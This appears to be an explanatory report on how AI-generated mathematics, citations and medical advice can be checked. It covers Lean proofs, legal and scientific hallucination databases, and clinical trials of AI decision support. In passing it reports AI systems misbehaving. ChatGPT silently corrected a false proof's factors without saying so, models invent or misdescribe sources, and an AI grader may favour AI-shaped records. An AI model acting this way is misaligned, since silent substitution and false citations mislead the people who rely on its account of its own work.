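They argue that no program can establish fidelity, however good it becomes. To compare a formal statement *S* with an informal question *Q*, a program would need a formal version of *Q*, which they call *S′*. Somebody would then have to decide whether *S′* faithfully represents *Q*, which is the original problem. The regress ends only when a person judges that some formal statement means what people intended. The idea goes back to the philosopher James Fetzer, who argued in 1988 that a proof about a program cannot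 establish how a physical machine will behave.

The argument shows that fidelity can't be a theorem, but not that checking it must remain laborious or that only a person can do it. An AI model can compare a formal statement with an informal one and report differences, though it can make mistakes, as a human expert can. Lean can also help indirectly. If a proof uses its own definition of a prime number, a short theorem can establish that this definition agrees with Mathlib's, which many people have read and used. The Riemann case shows how much this helps, since experts had checked the statement once and everyone could reuse their work.

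Kallel and El Louadi also measured how much there is to read. They examined ten results that OpenAI published on 1 August 2026, each with a Lean proof:

| Part of the release | Amount |
|---|---|
| Proofs | 20.6 MB |
| Statements | 55.6 KB |
| Theorem statements | 38 |
| Definitions written for this release | 218 |

The proofs are 379 times as long as the statements, so a reader who trusts the kernel can skip more than 99.7% of the material. The rest is hard to read because it has 218 local definitions. OpenAI's code imports Mathlib but often redefines the main concepts, so a reader has to compare each definition with the usual one. The statement about the closest vector problem, which matters for cryptography, has 40 local definitions, including a model of a computer. OpenAI's records list the release as reviewed by AI agents, although a person may have read the statements without recording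 it.

Cheap generation makes the shortage of readers worse. OpenAI reported that each problem cost less than $2,000 in computation, so a million dollars would pay for at least 500 results of this kind. If a specialist needs three days to check each statement, checking 500 would take one person more than six years, and some fields have only a handful of specialists who can also read Lean.

The measurements come from one release by one company. Some local definitions were necessary because Mathlib lacked the concepts, and as Mathlib grows, fewer statements will need their own definitions. Kallel and El Louadi accept that more mathematicians are learning Lean, but expect the shortage to last for years.

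### The dispute over Connes's conjecture

One of the ten results disproved Connes's rigidity conjecture. A mathematical group is a collection of operations that can be combined and undone, such as the rotations of a cube. Mathematicians can build an object called a von Neumann algebra from any group, and different groups sometimes give the same algebra. Around 1980, Alain Connes conjectured that this never happens when the groups satisfy two technical conditions, ICC and property (T).

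OpenAI's model built pairs of different groups that satisfy both conditions and have the same algebra. In the simplest pair, one group contains an operation that must be repeated four times to get back to the start, and the other contains no such operation. The proof took 37,000 lines of Lean.

A critique by J. L. Nielsen appeared the next day. 梦晨 reports that Nielsen traced the code from beginning to end and concluded that one of the groups satisfied neither condition. He supplied two Lean proofs and argued that OpenAI had proved something unrelated to the conjecture. An OpenAI mathematician publicly rejected this, and other readers found an apparent error in the critique. Some also noticed that its text looked machine-generated and that Nielsen's institution seemed to exist only as a website. Four weeks later, Kallel and El Louadi wrote that the dispute was still unresolved and that some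 people had asked language models who was right. In mid-September, the mathematician theHigherGeometer (2026) was still repeating the critique's conclusion, in a post, that the conjecture remained open.

Connes's rigidity conjecture is false. Zhou (2026), in *ICC property (T) groups without W*-superrigidity*, found another counterexample with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, independently of OpenAI and at about the same time. Zhou's two groups are built differently, so a mistake in OpenAI's groups wouldn't affect them. Weisstein's MathWorld entry, *Connes's Rigidity Conjecture*, now lists it as disproved.

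Zhou found one pair of groups, whereas OpenAI proved that an infinite family exists. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs*, found one expert assessment of that stronger result, which judged the construction sound. They found no confirmed error in any of the ten main theorems.

The participants could have used Lean to settle more of the dispute. Nielsen objected that OpenAI's lemmas might not apply to the groups it had built. Lean's kernel checks this, because it rejects a lemma applied to an object that doesn't meet the lemma's conditions. Kallel and El Louadi confirm that the formal statement includes the ICC condition and defines it in the standard way. If the kernel accepted the proof, the groups satisfy that condition, whatever the accompanying paper says about them. If Nielsen's Lean proofs also compile, they must be about different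 groups or use different definitions, unless Lean is inconsistent.

An expert still had to read the definitions. Kallel and El Louadi point to the definition of property (T) as one to check. It considers only spaces at the same level as the group in the hierarchy Lean uses to prevent paradoxes. This restriction should be harmless for countable groups such as these, because spaces at the lowest level are enough to test the property. The whole statement is 223 lines long, which Kallel and El Louadi call an afternoon's reading for the right person. They found no public record that such an expert had read it.

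A reviewer can also reject a correct proof. An early audit by Sienicki and Sienicki reported an apparently serious error in a probability formula in another of the ten results. The software that extracted text from the PDF had dropped a bar over one symbol, which turned the probability of failing into the probability of succeeding. They withdrew the objection after looking at the original.

### When the Lean proof isn't the written proof

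OpenAI also proved that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can "blow up", meaning that the fluid's speed becomes infinite at some point. It published a long paper and a Lean proof. Scientific American reported that the Lean check all but guaranteed the proof's correctness. The check does give that assurance for the theorem, but not for the paper.

In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) compared a paper's argument with the corresponding Lean proof and found that they differ. In one place, the paper bounds a quantity using four extra derivatives (rates of change) of a function, while the Lean code needs five and so proves a weaker bound. In another, the Lean code uses a different method and reaches a different inequality. They conclude that the Lean proof doesn't show the paper to be right, but they don't claim that the paper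 is wrong.

They show how this can happen with a school-level problem, proving that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* ≥ −1. They gave ChatGPT a false proof, which factors the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², and asked for a Lean version. ChatGPT used the correct factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), without saying so, and Lean accepted the result. A user who saw only that the Lean version had passed might conclude that the original argument was correct.

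An AI model that has to produce compiling code will repair or replace any step in a paper's proof that doesn't work. The compiled proof can therefore establish the theorem without showing that the paper's own argument is correct. Mathematicians often read papers to borrow intermediate results, so somebody who takes the four-derivative bound from the Navier–Stokes paper is relying on a claim that Lean hasn't checked.

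Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical writing is harder than the halting problem. Like Wentworth's use of the halting problem, this rules out a method that works for every text. It doesn't establish how well a model can translate a particular paper whose author is willing to clear up ambiguities. The problem doesn't arise for the Riemann proof, because no written proof accompanies the code.

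### Proofs that nobody has read

In 1979 the computer scientists Richard De Millo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that proofs make people confident through a social process. Mathematicians read a proof, doubt it, simplify it, teach it and use it in other work, and a theorem that survives this becomes reliable. De Millo and his co-authors concluded that long mechanical proofs of a program's correctness could not give people the confidence that ordinary proofs do, because nobody wants to read them and so they never go through this process.

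The Lean and Mathlib communities had full confidence in the Riemann proof within a day, although nobody had read it. This counts against the idea that people must read a proof before they can trust it. Over the years, though, many people had read and tested other things the proof relied on, such as Mathlib's definitions, the kernel and the independent checkers.

Reading is also less reliable than the argument suggests. Bayer, Benzmüller and colleagues argue in *Mathematical Proof Between Generations* that mathematicians' everyday proofs fall well short of their own definition of a proof, and that proof assistants can help to close the gap. On the day of the Riemann release, a mathematician posted a 940-page human-written proof of the same hypothesis. An expert had been reading it for months, and readers using AI models reported problems in it within hours. Lipton himself noted in a blog post,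 *the future of mathematics*, that the question in 1979 was whether programming should become more like mathematics, and that by 2020 people were asking the reverse.

Other mathematicians can also use a formal proof without reading it. *Formal Proof of an Anisotropic Calderón Uniqueness Theorem* reports that one has already built on a result from OpenAI's October release in new Lean proofs about a different topic in number theory. The kernel guarantees that the new proofs use the earlier result correctly. Such reuse is part of the process that De Millo and his co-authors described, except that a computer checks the proof instead of a person reading it.

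Their objection is stronger as a point about understanding. Alpöge's short description of the Riemann proof makes no sense to experts in the field, and one told Quanta Magazine that the Lean code was the only reason to take it seriously. *Moonshine Conjecture Formalized* (2026) adds that the largest formal proofs are now too big for any one person to read and understand. According to Torres, the mathematician Terence Tao ranks recent AI proofs by how "digested" they are, from those people can read to those that exist only in Lean, and he puts the Riemann proof at the Lean-only end.

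How much this matters depends on what somebody wants from the theorem. In 1976 the computer scientist Gary Miller published a fast test for prime numbers that is always right if a generalised form of the Riemann hypothesis is true. Alpöge's code proves that form too, so a programmer can now rely on the test without knowing anything about the proof. But a mathematician who wants to adapt the proof's ideas to another problem has to wait until somebody works out what those ideas are.

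## How much does looking up a citation settle?

When a Lean proof uses an earlier theorem, the kernel checks that the theorem exists and applies. A citation in ordinary writing only gives readers a place to look, and they have to find out for themselves whether the source supports the claim.

Suppose the model's reply to the pharmacist cites an article and quotes it as reporting that, in hospitals that adopted the reorder rule, "stock-outs fell by 31%". (A stock-out is when a hospital runs out of a drug.) The pharmacist can make four checks, each of which usually costs more than the one before:

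| Check | What the pharmacist does | Time | What can still be wrong after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existence: is there such an article? | Searches a database for the title and authors | 1 minute | The article may be about something else |
| Quotation: does it contain those words? | Opens the article and searches for them | 5 minutes, with access to the full text | The words may refer to other drugs or another rule |
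| Support: does it back the claim? | Reads the methods and results | Half an hour | The study may have reached the wrong conclusion |
| Accuracy: is the article itself right? | Looks for flaws and for other studies, or waits for a new trial | A day for the search, a year or more for a trial | The pharmacist's hospital may differ from those in the studies |

Suppose the one-minute lookup confirms that the article exists and contains the quoted words. The pharmacist would still have to read the article to learn that the hospitals used to reorder by eye. It supports the claim that the rule works better than guessing, but not that it works better than the pharmacist's current fixed schedule. Reading it would also show that the hospitals installed new stock software in the same month they adopted the rule, so the software may have caused the improvement.

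### Does the source exist?

The best-known failures of this check are in court. In 2023 a judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers for filing a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had made up. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a database of rulings in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. It contained 2,334 cases on 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Most involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*).

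The number of cases per quarter fell during 2026, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin mainly credits better AI models and tools. Some of the fall may disappear as he finds more rulings. In the spring he described a plateau of 350 to 400 cases a quarter, according to Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them*, but the database now has more than 400 for each of the first two quarters.

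The database covers only errors that a court noticed, and courts are most likely to notice the ones that are easiest to find. Of 50 entries that Charlotin lists for the two weeks to 6 May 2026, 42 involve invented material, 12 false quotations and 15 misrepresentations of real material, with some entries involving more than one. This doesn't show that invented cases are the most common error, because an opposing lawyer can expose one with a quick search but has to read a misrepresented case to expose it.

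Scientific papers have the same problem on a larger scale. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in papers from three preprint sites and PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical articles. Some real references never match a database, because of misspellings or obscure sources, so they measured how much the share of unmatched titles had risen since before ChatGPT. By August 2025 it had risen by 0.39 percentage points on arXiv and 1.91 percentage points on SSRN, a site for social science and law. Projecting the trend to the end of the year, they estimated that there were 146,932 invented references across the four collections in 2025.

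An audit in *The Lancet*, led by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University, confirmed 4,046 invented references in 2,810 biomedical papers published between January 2023 and February 2026. Zhao and colleagues estimate twice as many invented references for PubMed Central in August 2025 alone. Differences in method explain at least some of the gap. The *Lancet* audit counted individual references and checked only those with an identification number, so it missed any invented reference without one. According to *Practical Neurology*, the auditors estimated how many of the references they flagged were really invented, but not how many invented references they had missed.

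Both studies found a steep rise. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) reports that in the *Lancet* audit, the share of papers with at least one invented reference rose from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026. Neither study proves that AI invented any particular reference, because paper mills, businesses that sell fake research, also invent references.

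Few of these references get caught. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of those submitted to arXiv pass moderation. They also followed 2,241 biology preprints with unmatched references into journals and found that 85.3% of the invented references survived editing and peer review. Topaz told ThePrint that 98.4% of the papers his team had flagged remained uncorrected.

### Why even the cheap check needs people

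Software could in principle look up every reference before publication, but it rejects many real ones. Badalova and Mayr tested five free tools on 104 references from three documents. They had established by hand that 71 references were sound and 33 were invented or had serious errors:

| Tool | Faulty references caught (of 33) | Sound references wrongly flagged (of 71) |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
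| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

Misread PDFs and gaps in the databases caused some of the mistakes. Suppose RefChecker performed the same on 1,000 ordinary references, four of which were invented. It would probably flag all four, along with about 505 real ones. Checking the flagged references by hand, at a minute each, would take more than eight hours.

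Three documents are a small sample, and better matching is possible. Zhao and colleagues matched 95.1% of references on their first pass. After two rounds of cleaning, and before a final search of Google Scholar, 1.54% remained unmatched. That is still about four times the rate of invented references on arXiv, so most of the references unmatched at that stage were real.

Some references are partly real. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of papers on computing education, describes one with a real title and venue but entirely the wrong authors, all of them prominent in the field. A search for the title alone would not reveal the error. The auditors began with 464 suspicious references and, after conservative manual checks, confirmed 30 as invented. In the proceedings of the field's main conference, confirmed cases rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026.

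Invented sources can also become harder to detect as people repeat them. Zhao and colleagues accepted a reference as real if Google Scholar showed several papers citing a work with that title, so an invented article would pass if enough authors had copied it. In law, a text search for an invented case may now bring up the ruling that exposed it. Invented cases have also reached official decisions. In April 2026 a Quebec court annulled an arbitrator's award because it relied on authorities that didn't exist.

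### Does the source support the claim?

A Delaware case shows the difference between checking that a quotation is real and checking that the source supports the claim. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how the defendants in *Leiske v. Kidd* told the court that the other side's brief contained invented quotations and legal principles. The lawyer responsible admitted using AI to revise the brief without verifying its citations, and filed a corrected version the next day. The correction removed the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions of the cases, so the brief's claims had no more support than before.

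Checking whether a source supports a claim takes longer than checking that it exists, because there is more to compare. Jung, Yoo and colleagues (2026), in *Citation integrity in the AI era*, recommend that medical editors ask whether the cited article covers the same patients, treatment and outcome as the claim, and whether it found an effect with the direction, size and certainty that the claim states. They think that software can do most of the checking that a reference exists, but that a person has to decide whether it supports the claim.

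AI answers fail this check much more often than published papers fail the existence check. SourceCheckup, a 2025 study, compared medical statements by language models with the sources the models cited. According to *When fluency outpaces provenance*, the study found that valid links didn't ensure that the sources fully supported the answers, even when the model had searched for sources before answering.

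*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reviews several newer tests of research agents, AI systems that search the web and write long reports with citations. In a 2025 benchmark of 100 PhD-level tasks, citation accuracy (whether the cited page supports the claim) ranged from 78% for OpenAI's Deep Research to 94% for Claude with web search. On 100 tasks taken from real use of the AI search service Perplexity, the best system scored 65% for citation quality. The two benchmarks score citations differently, so the figures don't show that agents have become worse.

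*Cited but Not Verified* (2026) tested 14 models and found that their links consistently worked and led to relevant pages, but every provider's models scored lowest on the third measure, factual accuracy. When the models searched more, their accuracy fell, although the links looked as good as before. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) traced citation errors through systems of several agents and found that most agents made many mistakes, except those that summarised a single document. Both results suggest that models lose track of which claim came from which source when they combine many sources.

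Legal research tools that retrieve real cases before answering also hallucinate, meaning they produce false or invented content. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33%. Today's tools may hallucinate less.

People miscited real work long before AI. Ansorge (2026), in *From existence checking to semantic auditing*, considers this much more common than inventing references, and gives an example from research on water use. A published paper cites a 2024 article for the definition of "virtual water", the water used to make a product, although the geographer John Anthony Allan introduced the term in the 1990s. Ansorge spotted the error without looking anything up, but only because water use is Ansorge's field.

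A typical paper cites fifty or more works, and journals often give unpaid reviewers ten days to two weeks. Looking up whether fifty cited works exist would take less than an hour, but checking whether each one supports the claim it is cited for would take 25 hours, at half an hour per citation. Ansorge writes that most citations therefore go unchecked.

### Is the source itself right?

In law, checking whether a ruling still stands can be one of the quicker checks. A citator is a database that records whether later courts have overturned or weakened a ruling. A lawyer with a subscription can consult one in a minute or so, much less time than it takes to read the case. The check is still necessary. Hicks cites a test in which even the strongest AI models sometimes relied on decisions that courts had set aside.

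The citator works well because courts decide what the law is and publish their decisions. Science has no equivalent authority. A journal can retract a paper, but the lack of a retraction is weak evidence that the paper is right. If journals have left nearly all papers with invented references uncorrected, they are unlikely to have corrected most errors that are harder to find.

### Why a real reference can mislead more than an invented one

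Looking up a citation is the easiest check, and it exposes an invented reference but not a real one that doesn't support the claim. A reader who finds that the reference exists may assume that no further check is necessary.

Suppose a model gives 100 citations, of which 2 are invented and 15 are real but don't support the claims they are cited for. Looking up all 100 removes the 2 invented ones, which lowers the share of bad citations from 17% to about 15% (15 of 98). A reader who sees 98 real articles may well believe the error rate has fallen much further.

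Believing that only 2% of the remaining citations are bad can lead a reader to make a bad decision about whether to read the articles. If reading one costs $30 of a specialist's time and catches 90% of bad citations, the actual share of bad citations makes it worthwhile when a mistake would cost more than about $218. At 2%, reading seems worthwhile only when a mistake would cost more than about $1,667. A reader who stands to lose $1,000 would therefore skip a check that is well worth making.

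An invented reference also serves as a warning, because a pharmacist who finds one in a reply has good reason to distrust the rest. This warning becomes rarer as models improve, even if they still misdescribe their sources. In *Performance of 5 Large Language Models in Perioperative Consultation for Pediatric Hypospadias*, a small test of medical answers, reviewers could verify all 47 references from OpenEvidence, a medical search tool, whereas DeepSeek had invented 13 of its 39. The reviewers classified the references only by whether they were authentic, so OpenEvidence's perfect score doesn't show that the sources supported its advice.

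A real reference is still more useful to anyone who opens it, because they can discover the mistake and may find the right answer on the same page. A real but irrelevant source is therefore most dangerous to readers who confirm that it exists but don't read it. References can also encourage people to check. In the experiment with 308 people described earlier, participants relied less on a model's wrong answers when it provided sources.

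### Records that exist in only one place

If several large databases don't list a journal article, it probably doesn't exist. A letter in an archive is harder to rule out, because there may be only one copy and the catalogue may describe only the box that contains it.

In its *Important notice*, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) warns researchers who use its archives that chatbots invent catalogue numbers, descriptions of documents and even platforms that have never existed. It adds that if nobody can find a record, the ICRC isn't necessarily withholding it. The reference may be incomplete, another institution may hold the document, or an AI model may have made up the reference. Heise's *AI*, a news report from December 2025, describes the ICRC as the latest in a growing list of institutions to complain publicly about requests for records that AI has invented.

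Vergano reports in *AI Slop Is Spurring Record Requests for Imaginary Journals* that the Library of Virginia estimates ChatGPT generates 15% of the reference questions it receives by email. Some cite invented publications or invented original documents. Sarah Falls, who manages the library's work with researchers, says it is much harder for her staff to prove that a unique record doesn't exist.

Confirming that a cited source exists is usually quicker than showing that it doesn't, for the same reason that finding one example is quicker than ruling out all of them. Suppose a researcher asks an archivist for a letter in box 12 of a 40-box collection, and each box takes 15 minutes to search. If the reference is right, the archivist finds the letter within 15 minutes. If the letter isn't in box 12, somebody may have misfiled it, and searching the other 39 boxes would take nearly ten hours. Even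 if that search finds nothing, the letter could be in another collection.

A failed search is also weaker evidence that a citation is invented when it cites an archival record rather than a journal article. Suppose that half of the records people ask for are invented, and that a search finds 80% of the real ones. After a failed search, the record still has a one in six chance of being real. If databases list 99% of real journal articles, the same calculation for an article gives a chance of about 1%.

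Some invented records are easy to dismiss. The ICRC knows which platforms it runs, so it can immediately reject a reference to the "International Humanitarian Digital Repository". For references that are harder to dismiss, the Library of Virginia plans to ask researchers to vet their sources first and to disclose whether a reference came from AI. It will probably also limit how long its staff spend verifying each request. The limit will save staff time, but archivists will sometimes stop looking too soon and miss real documents.

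### What an automated search costs

Searches that find nothing also add to the cost of checking with an AI agent. Huang and colleagues counted such searches in the cost of checking false news articles, and found that checking cost between 3.6 and 169 times as much as generating them.

The ratio varies so much mainly because some models are far cheaper than others:

| Model that wrote the article | Cost to generate (cents) | Cost to check (cents) | Ratio |
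|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.34 | 15.48 | 3.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.38 | 17.89 | 13.0 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.13 | 21.60 | 169.0 |

Grok's articles cost only 40% more to check than Gemini's, but they cost about 97% less to generate. Free web searches would make checking cheaper, but it would still cost more than generation on average, because running the checking model alone cost more than four times as much as generating the article.

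These figures are for deliberately false articles, so they may not apply to ordinary AI answers. They exclude attempts that didn't produce a usable article, which makes generation look slightly cheaper than it was. They also include what the agent spent when it didn't reach an answer, so checking a claim that depended on private records could cost the full amount and still not settle it.

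## How can medical claims be checked when the outcome comes late or differs between patients?

Many medical claims are about what will happen to a patient, so a doctor may have to act on them before there is an outcome to check them against. A citation, by contrast, can be checked against existing documents.

Suppose a doctor asks an AI model about a patient with a sore throat and a lump in the neck. The reply might contain the first four of these claims, and the doctor might later add the fifth:

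| Claim | Check | Time | What remains uncertain after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| The usual adult dose of amoxicillin is 500 mg every eight hours | Look it up in a formulary | Minutes | Whether the dose suits this patient |
| Bacteria are causing the sore throat | Grow a throat swab in a laboratory | A day or two | Whether the patient carries the bacteria harmlessly and has a virus as well |
| The lump is harmless | Examine a tissue sample (a biopsy), or see whether the lump grows | Days for a biopsy, months for follow-up | Whether the needle missed the diseased part |
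| Ten days of antibiotics prevent more relapses than five | Run a randomised trial | Years | Whether this patient resembles those in the trial |
| This patient recovered because of the antibiotic | None, because nobody can observe the same patient without the antibiotic | Never | |

A randomised trial uses chance to decide who gets which treatment, so that the groups differ only in their treatment and by luck.

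Even a biopsy result depends on a pathologist's judgement. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) cites research in which pathologists reading breast biopsies reached 75.3% concordance, and only 48% on borderline samples. In another study, pathologists who read the same borderline samples twice agreed with themselves 53% of the time.

### Why one patient's recovery doesn't verify the advice

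Most sore throats get better without treatment. Suppose 90% of patients recover within a week without antibiotics, and a doctor thinks an antibiotic is equally likely to raise this to 95% or to do nothing. If a patient takes it and recovers within a week, the probability that the drug works rises from 50% to 51.4%, because recovery was almost as likely either way. If the patient doesn't recover, the probability falls to 33%, which doesn't settle whether the drug works. A trial would need about 430 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

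A trial measures the average effect, which can hide large differences between patients. Suppose that, of every 100 patients, a drug cures 10 who would otherwise have stayed ill but prevents 5 others from recovering. The trial would show 5 more recoveries per 100, the same result as for a drug that cures 5 and harms nobody. Researchers can tell the two drugs apart only if the harmed patients share a recorded trait, such as weak kidneys, and the trial includes enough of them.

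### When the proxy improves and more patients die

Because trials that count deaths are slow, doctors often rely on proxies such as blood pressure, tumour size or heart rhythm. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) is a well-known case in which a proxy failed.

A heart attack can damage the heart's electrical system and cause extra heartbeats. *How to Assess the Epistemic Wrongness of Sponsorship Bias?* explains that these can develop into a fatal rhythm, so it seemed reasonable to expect drugs that suppressed them to save lives. A doctor could use a portable heart monitor to confirm that a drug was suppressing the extra beats. But by 1985 there were signs that one of the drugs, flecainide, could itself cause dangerous rhythms, according to *Wide Spectrum of Flecainide Toxicity*. The CAST trial began in 1987 to find out whether suppressing the extra beats prevented deaths.

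*Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease* reports a trial of 1,498 people who had survived a heart attack and had at least six extra heartbeats an hour. The investigators gave 755 of them flecainide or a similar drug, encainide, and 743 a placebo. They stopped after an average of ten months because patients on the drugs were 2.5 times as likely to die (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.5) and 3.6 times as likely to die of an abnormal rhythm (1.7 to 7.9). They kept testing a third drug, which also suppressed the extra beats, but stopped that part early too because more patients were dying.

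A doctor who checked each patient's heart rhythm would have seen the treatment working until the patient died, because the heart monitor did not detect the drugs' harmful effect. *Reappraising Use of Flecainide for Atrial Fibrillation and Ventricular Arrhythmias* attributes the deaths to the drugs' effect on hearts with scar tissue and a poor blood supply.

In a smaller trial of another such drug, lorcainide, the rhythm measurements looked good partly because they left out patients who had died. *Outcome based subgroup analysis* reports that after six weeks, 2 of the 24 lorcainide patients still available for measurement had severe rhythm disturbances, compared with 13 of 34 on placebo. But 9 of the 48 patients who started on lorcainide had died, compared with 1 of 47 on placebo. The investigators concluded that the drug was effective against abnormal rhythms and noted that they hadn't designed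 the study to evaluate survival.

Doctors then applied CAST's result too widely. *Reappraising Use of Flecainide* says that guidelines extended the warning to patients with thickened hearts or diseases of the heart muscle, whom the trial hadn't studied. *Flecainide in Ventricular Arrhythmias* notes that this pushed doctors towards other drugs with their own toxic effects. So if a model cites CAST as evidence that flecainide is dangerous, the doctor has to check whether the patient resembles the ones in the trial. CAST doesn't establish that the drug is just as dangerous for other patients with heart disease, though it may be.

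### How far physicians agree about AI answers

When nobody can wait for the outcome, another expert usually checks the claim. HealthBench, released by OpenAI in 2025, tests models on health conversations. Physicians wrote criteria for a good answer, such as whether it tells the user to seek emergency care, and a grader decides whether each answer meets them. To measure how reliable this grading is, OpenAI had physicians independently grade some of the same answers.

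Borgohain and Mariathas analysed 60,896 of these judgements by 186 physicians. Each case was one answer and one criterion, and nearly all cases had two graders. The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases. Much of their agreement on the rest could be due to chance, because they passed 77% of answers overall, and two people who each passed 77% at random would agree about 65% of the time.

Suppose every case has a correct verdict and each physician misses it equally often and independently. Two physicians would disagree on 22.5% of cases if each were wrong on about 13%. A perfect model graded by one physician would score about 87%. Differences between models would shrink by about a quarter, so a true gap of 10 points would be measured as 7.4. With enough cases, the scores could still rank the models correctly.

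Averaging physicians' ratings doesn't remove errors that all the physicians share. A panel of cardiologists in 1986 might well have agreed with an answer recommending flecainide after a heart attack. Replacing physicians with an AI grader that imitates them doesn't help either. HealthBench's grader, GPT-4.1, agrees with physicians about as often as they agree with each other, which makes it about as good as one more physician but doesn't show whether the physicians are right.

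Most of the variation in physicians' verdicts (81.8%) was specific to the case. Differences between criteria accounted for 15.8% and differences between physicians for 2.4%, so a few harsh or lenient graders weren't the main cause of disagreement. Physicians disagreed on 28.0% of cases where the question was ambiguous or left out information about the patient, compared with 13.4% where medicine had no clear answer and 13.2% where nothing was uncertain. A user can therefore make an answer easier to judge by giving more detail about the patient, although ambiguous or incomplete questions explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

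Agreement can be much higher when graders have a reference answer. *GPAgentBench-2K* (2026) had two senior physicians and an AI judge compare 200 AI outputs with known diagnoses and treatments. It measured agreement with kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa between the judge and the physicians was 0.92 for diagnoses and 0.89 for treatment plans. The equivalent figure for pairs of physicians in HealthBench is roughly 0.36. But comparing an answer with a reference is an easier task, and somebody still has to establish that the reference is right.

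### AI advice in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, uses a tool called AI Consult, in which OpenAI's GPT-4o reads the clinician's notes during a visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal. The clinician must acknowledge a red signal before continuing. Most of the clinicians are clinical officers, who have three years of training and a year's internship rather than a medical degree.

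*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without the tool. Penda had randomly assigned the tool to clinicians within each clinic. Independent physicians rated the records of 5,666 visits without knowing which had involved AI. They found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors in the AI group. OpenAI paid for the study, and some of its staff were co-authors.

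A randomised trial followed. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, enrolled 9,691 patients of 103 clinical officers between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts. The table shows results from both studies, with error rates worked out from the reductions that Korom and colleagues report:

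| Measure | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic errors, as rated by physicians (2025 study) | about 35% of visits | about 29% |
| Treatment errors, as rated by physicians (2025 study) | about 57% of visits | about 49% |
| Patients not feeling better after eight days (2025 study) | 4.3% | 3.8% |
| Treatment failure within 14 days (trial) | 2.0% | 2.2% |
| Hospital admission or death (trial) | 0.4% | 0.3% |

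The differences in the last three rows are small enough to be due to chance. When experts in the trial rated the visit records, the odds that they found the diagnosis appropriate were also 1.74 times as high for AI-assisted visits, and the odds that they found the treatment plan appropriate were 1.71 times as high.

Treatment failures were slightly more common with AI, yet NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* reported a 23% decrease. Both are right, because the 23% figure is adjusted for the clinic and the clinician. The AI and control groups saw patients at different clinics in very different proportions. At one clinic, for example, the AI group saw 329 patients and the control group 24. After the adjustment, Agweyu and colleagues estimated that AI reduced the odds of failure by 23%, but the result was compatible with anything from a 45% reduction to an 8%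 increase.

Physicians' ratings may have improved more than patients' health for several reasons. The raters saw only the records, and the tool prompted clinicians to write longer notes, so some of the improvement may have been in the notes rather than the care. When Korom and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rate the records, it found 22% fewer treatment errors, while the physicians found 13% fewer. They suggest that an AI rater may favour records that AI has helped to shape. The physicians also agreed only weakly with each other on whether a record contained an error (kappa between 0.22 and 0.29).

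The other reason is that most patients recover even when they are treated poorly. Physicians found treatment errors in more than half of the visits without AI, but only 4.3% of the patients who answered a follow-up call said they weren't feeling better. Whether patients sought care elsewhere was also a misleading sign of treatment quality. Patients given inappropriate medicines were less likely to do so (7.9%) than those given only appropriate ones (12.3%), perhaps because they had got the medicine they wanted.

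Detecting a real benefit would take a far larger trial, with about 139,000 people, Bilal Mateen, who co-authored the first trial, told NPR. Enrolling them at the first trial's pace would take more than three years. The AI advice cost 4 cents per patient, so providing it for half of the participants would cost less than $3,000.

By then the result would be about an old model. PATH (2025), the health nonprofit that sponsored the trial, announced it in March 2025, and *Nature Medicine* accepted the paper in June 2026. OpenAI had released stronger models than GPT-4o before the trial finished enrolling. Agweyu and colleagues describe their result as a benchmark for one point in time rather than a fixed estimate of what AI can do.

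Researchers can shorten a trial by measuring an outcome more common than death, but then they are relying on a proxy again. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) describes this as a choice between outcomes that are easier to attribute to the model and outcomes that matter more to patients. A planned trial of 1,000 patients in American intensive care units will measure an outcome of the first kind, medical errors, according to MedPath's *Prospective Evaluation of a Point-of-Care Artificial Intelligence Model in Critical Care Outcomes*.

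### What it costs to reach a diagnosis

A diagnosis is often easier to verify than a treatment effect, but the tests can cost thousands of dollars. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), a Microsoft study, measures this cost by turning 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into exercises. Each exercise begins with two or three sentences about a patient. A physician or AI model then asks questions and orders tests, and another model reveals each result only on request. Each test has a price from an American health system, and each round of questions counts as a $300 visit.

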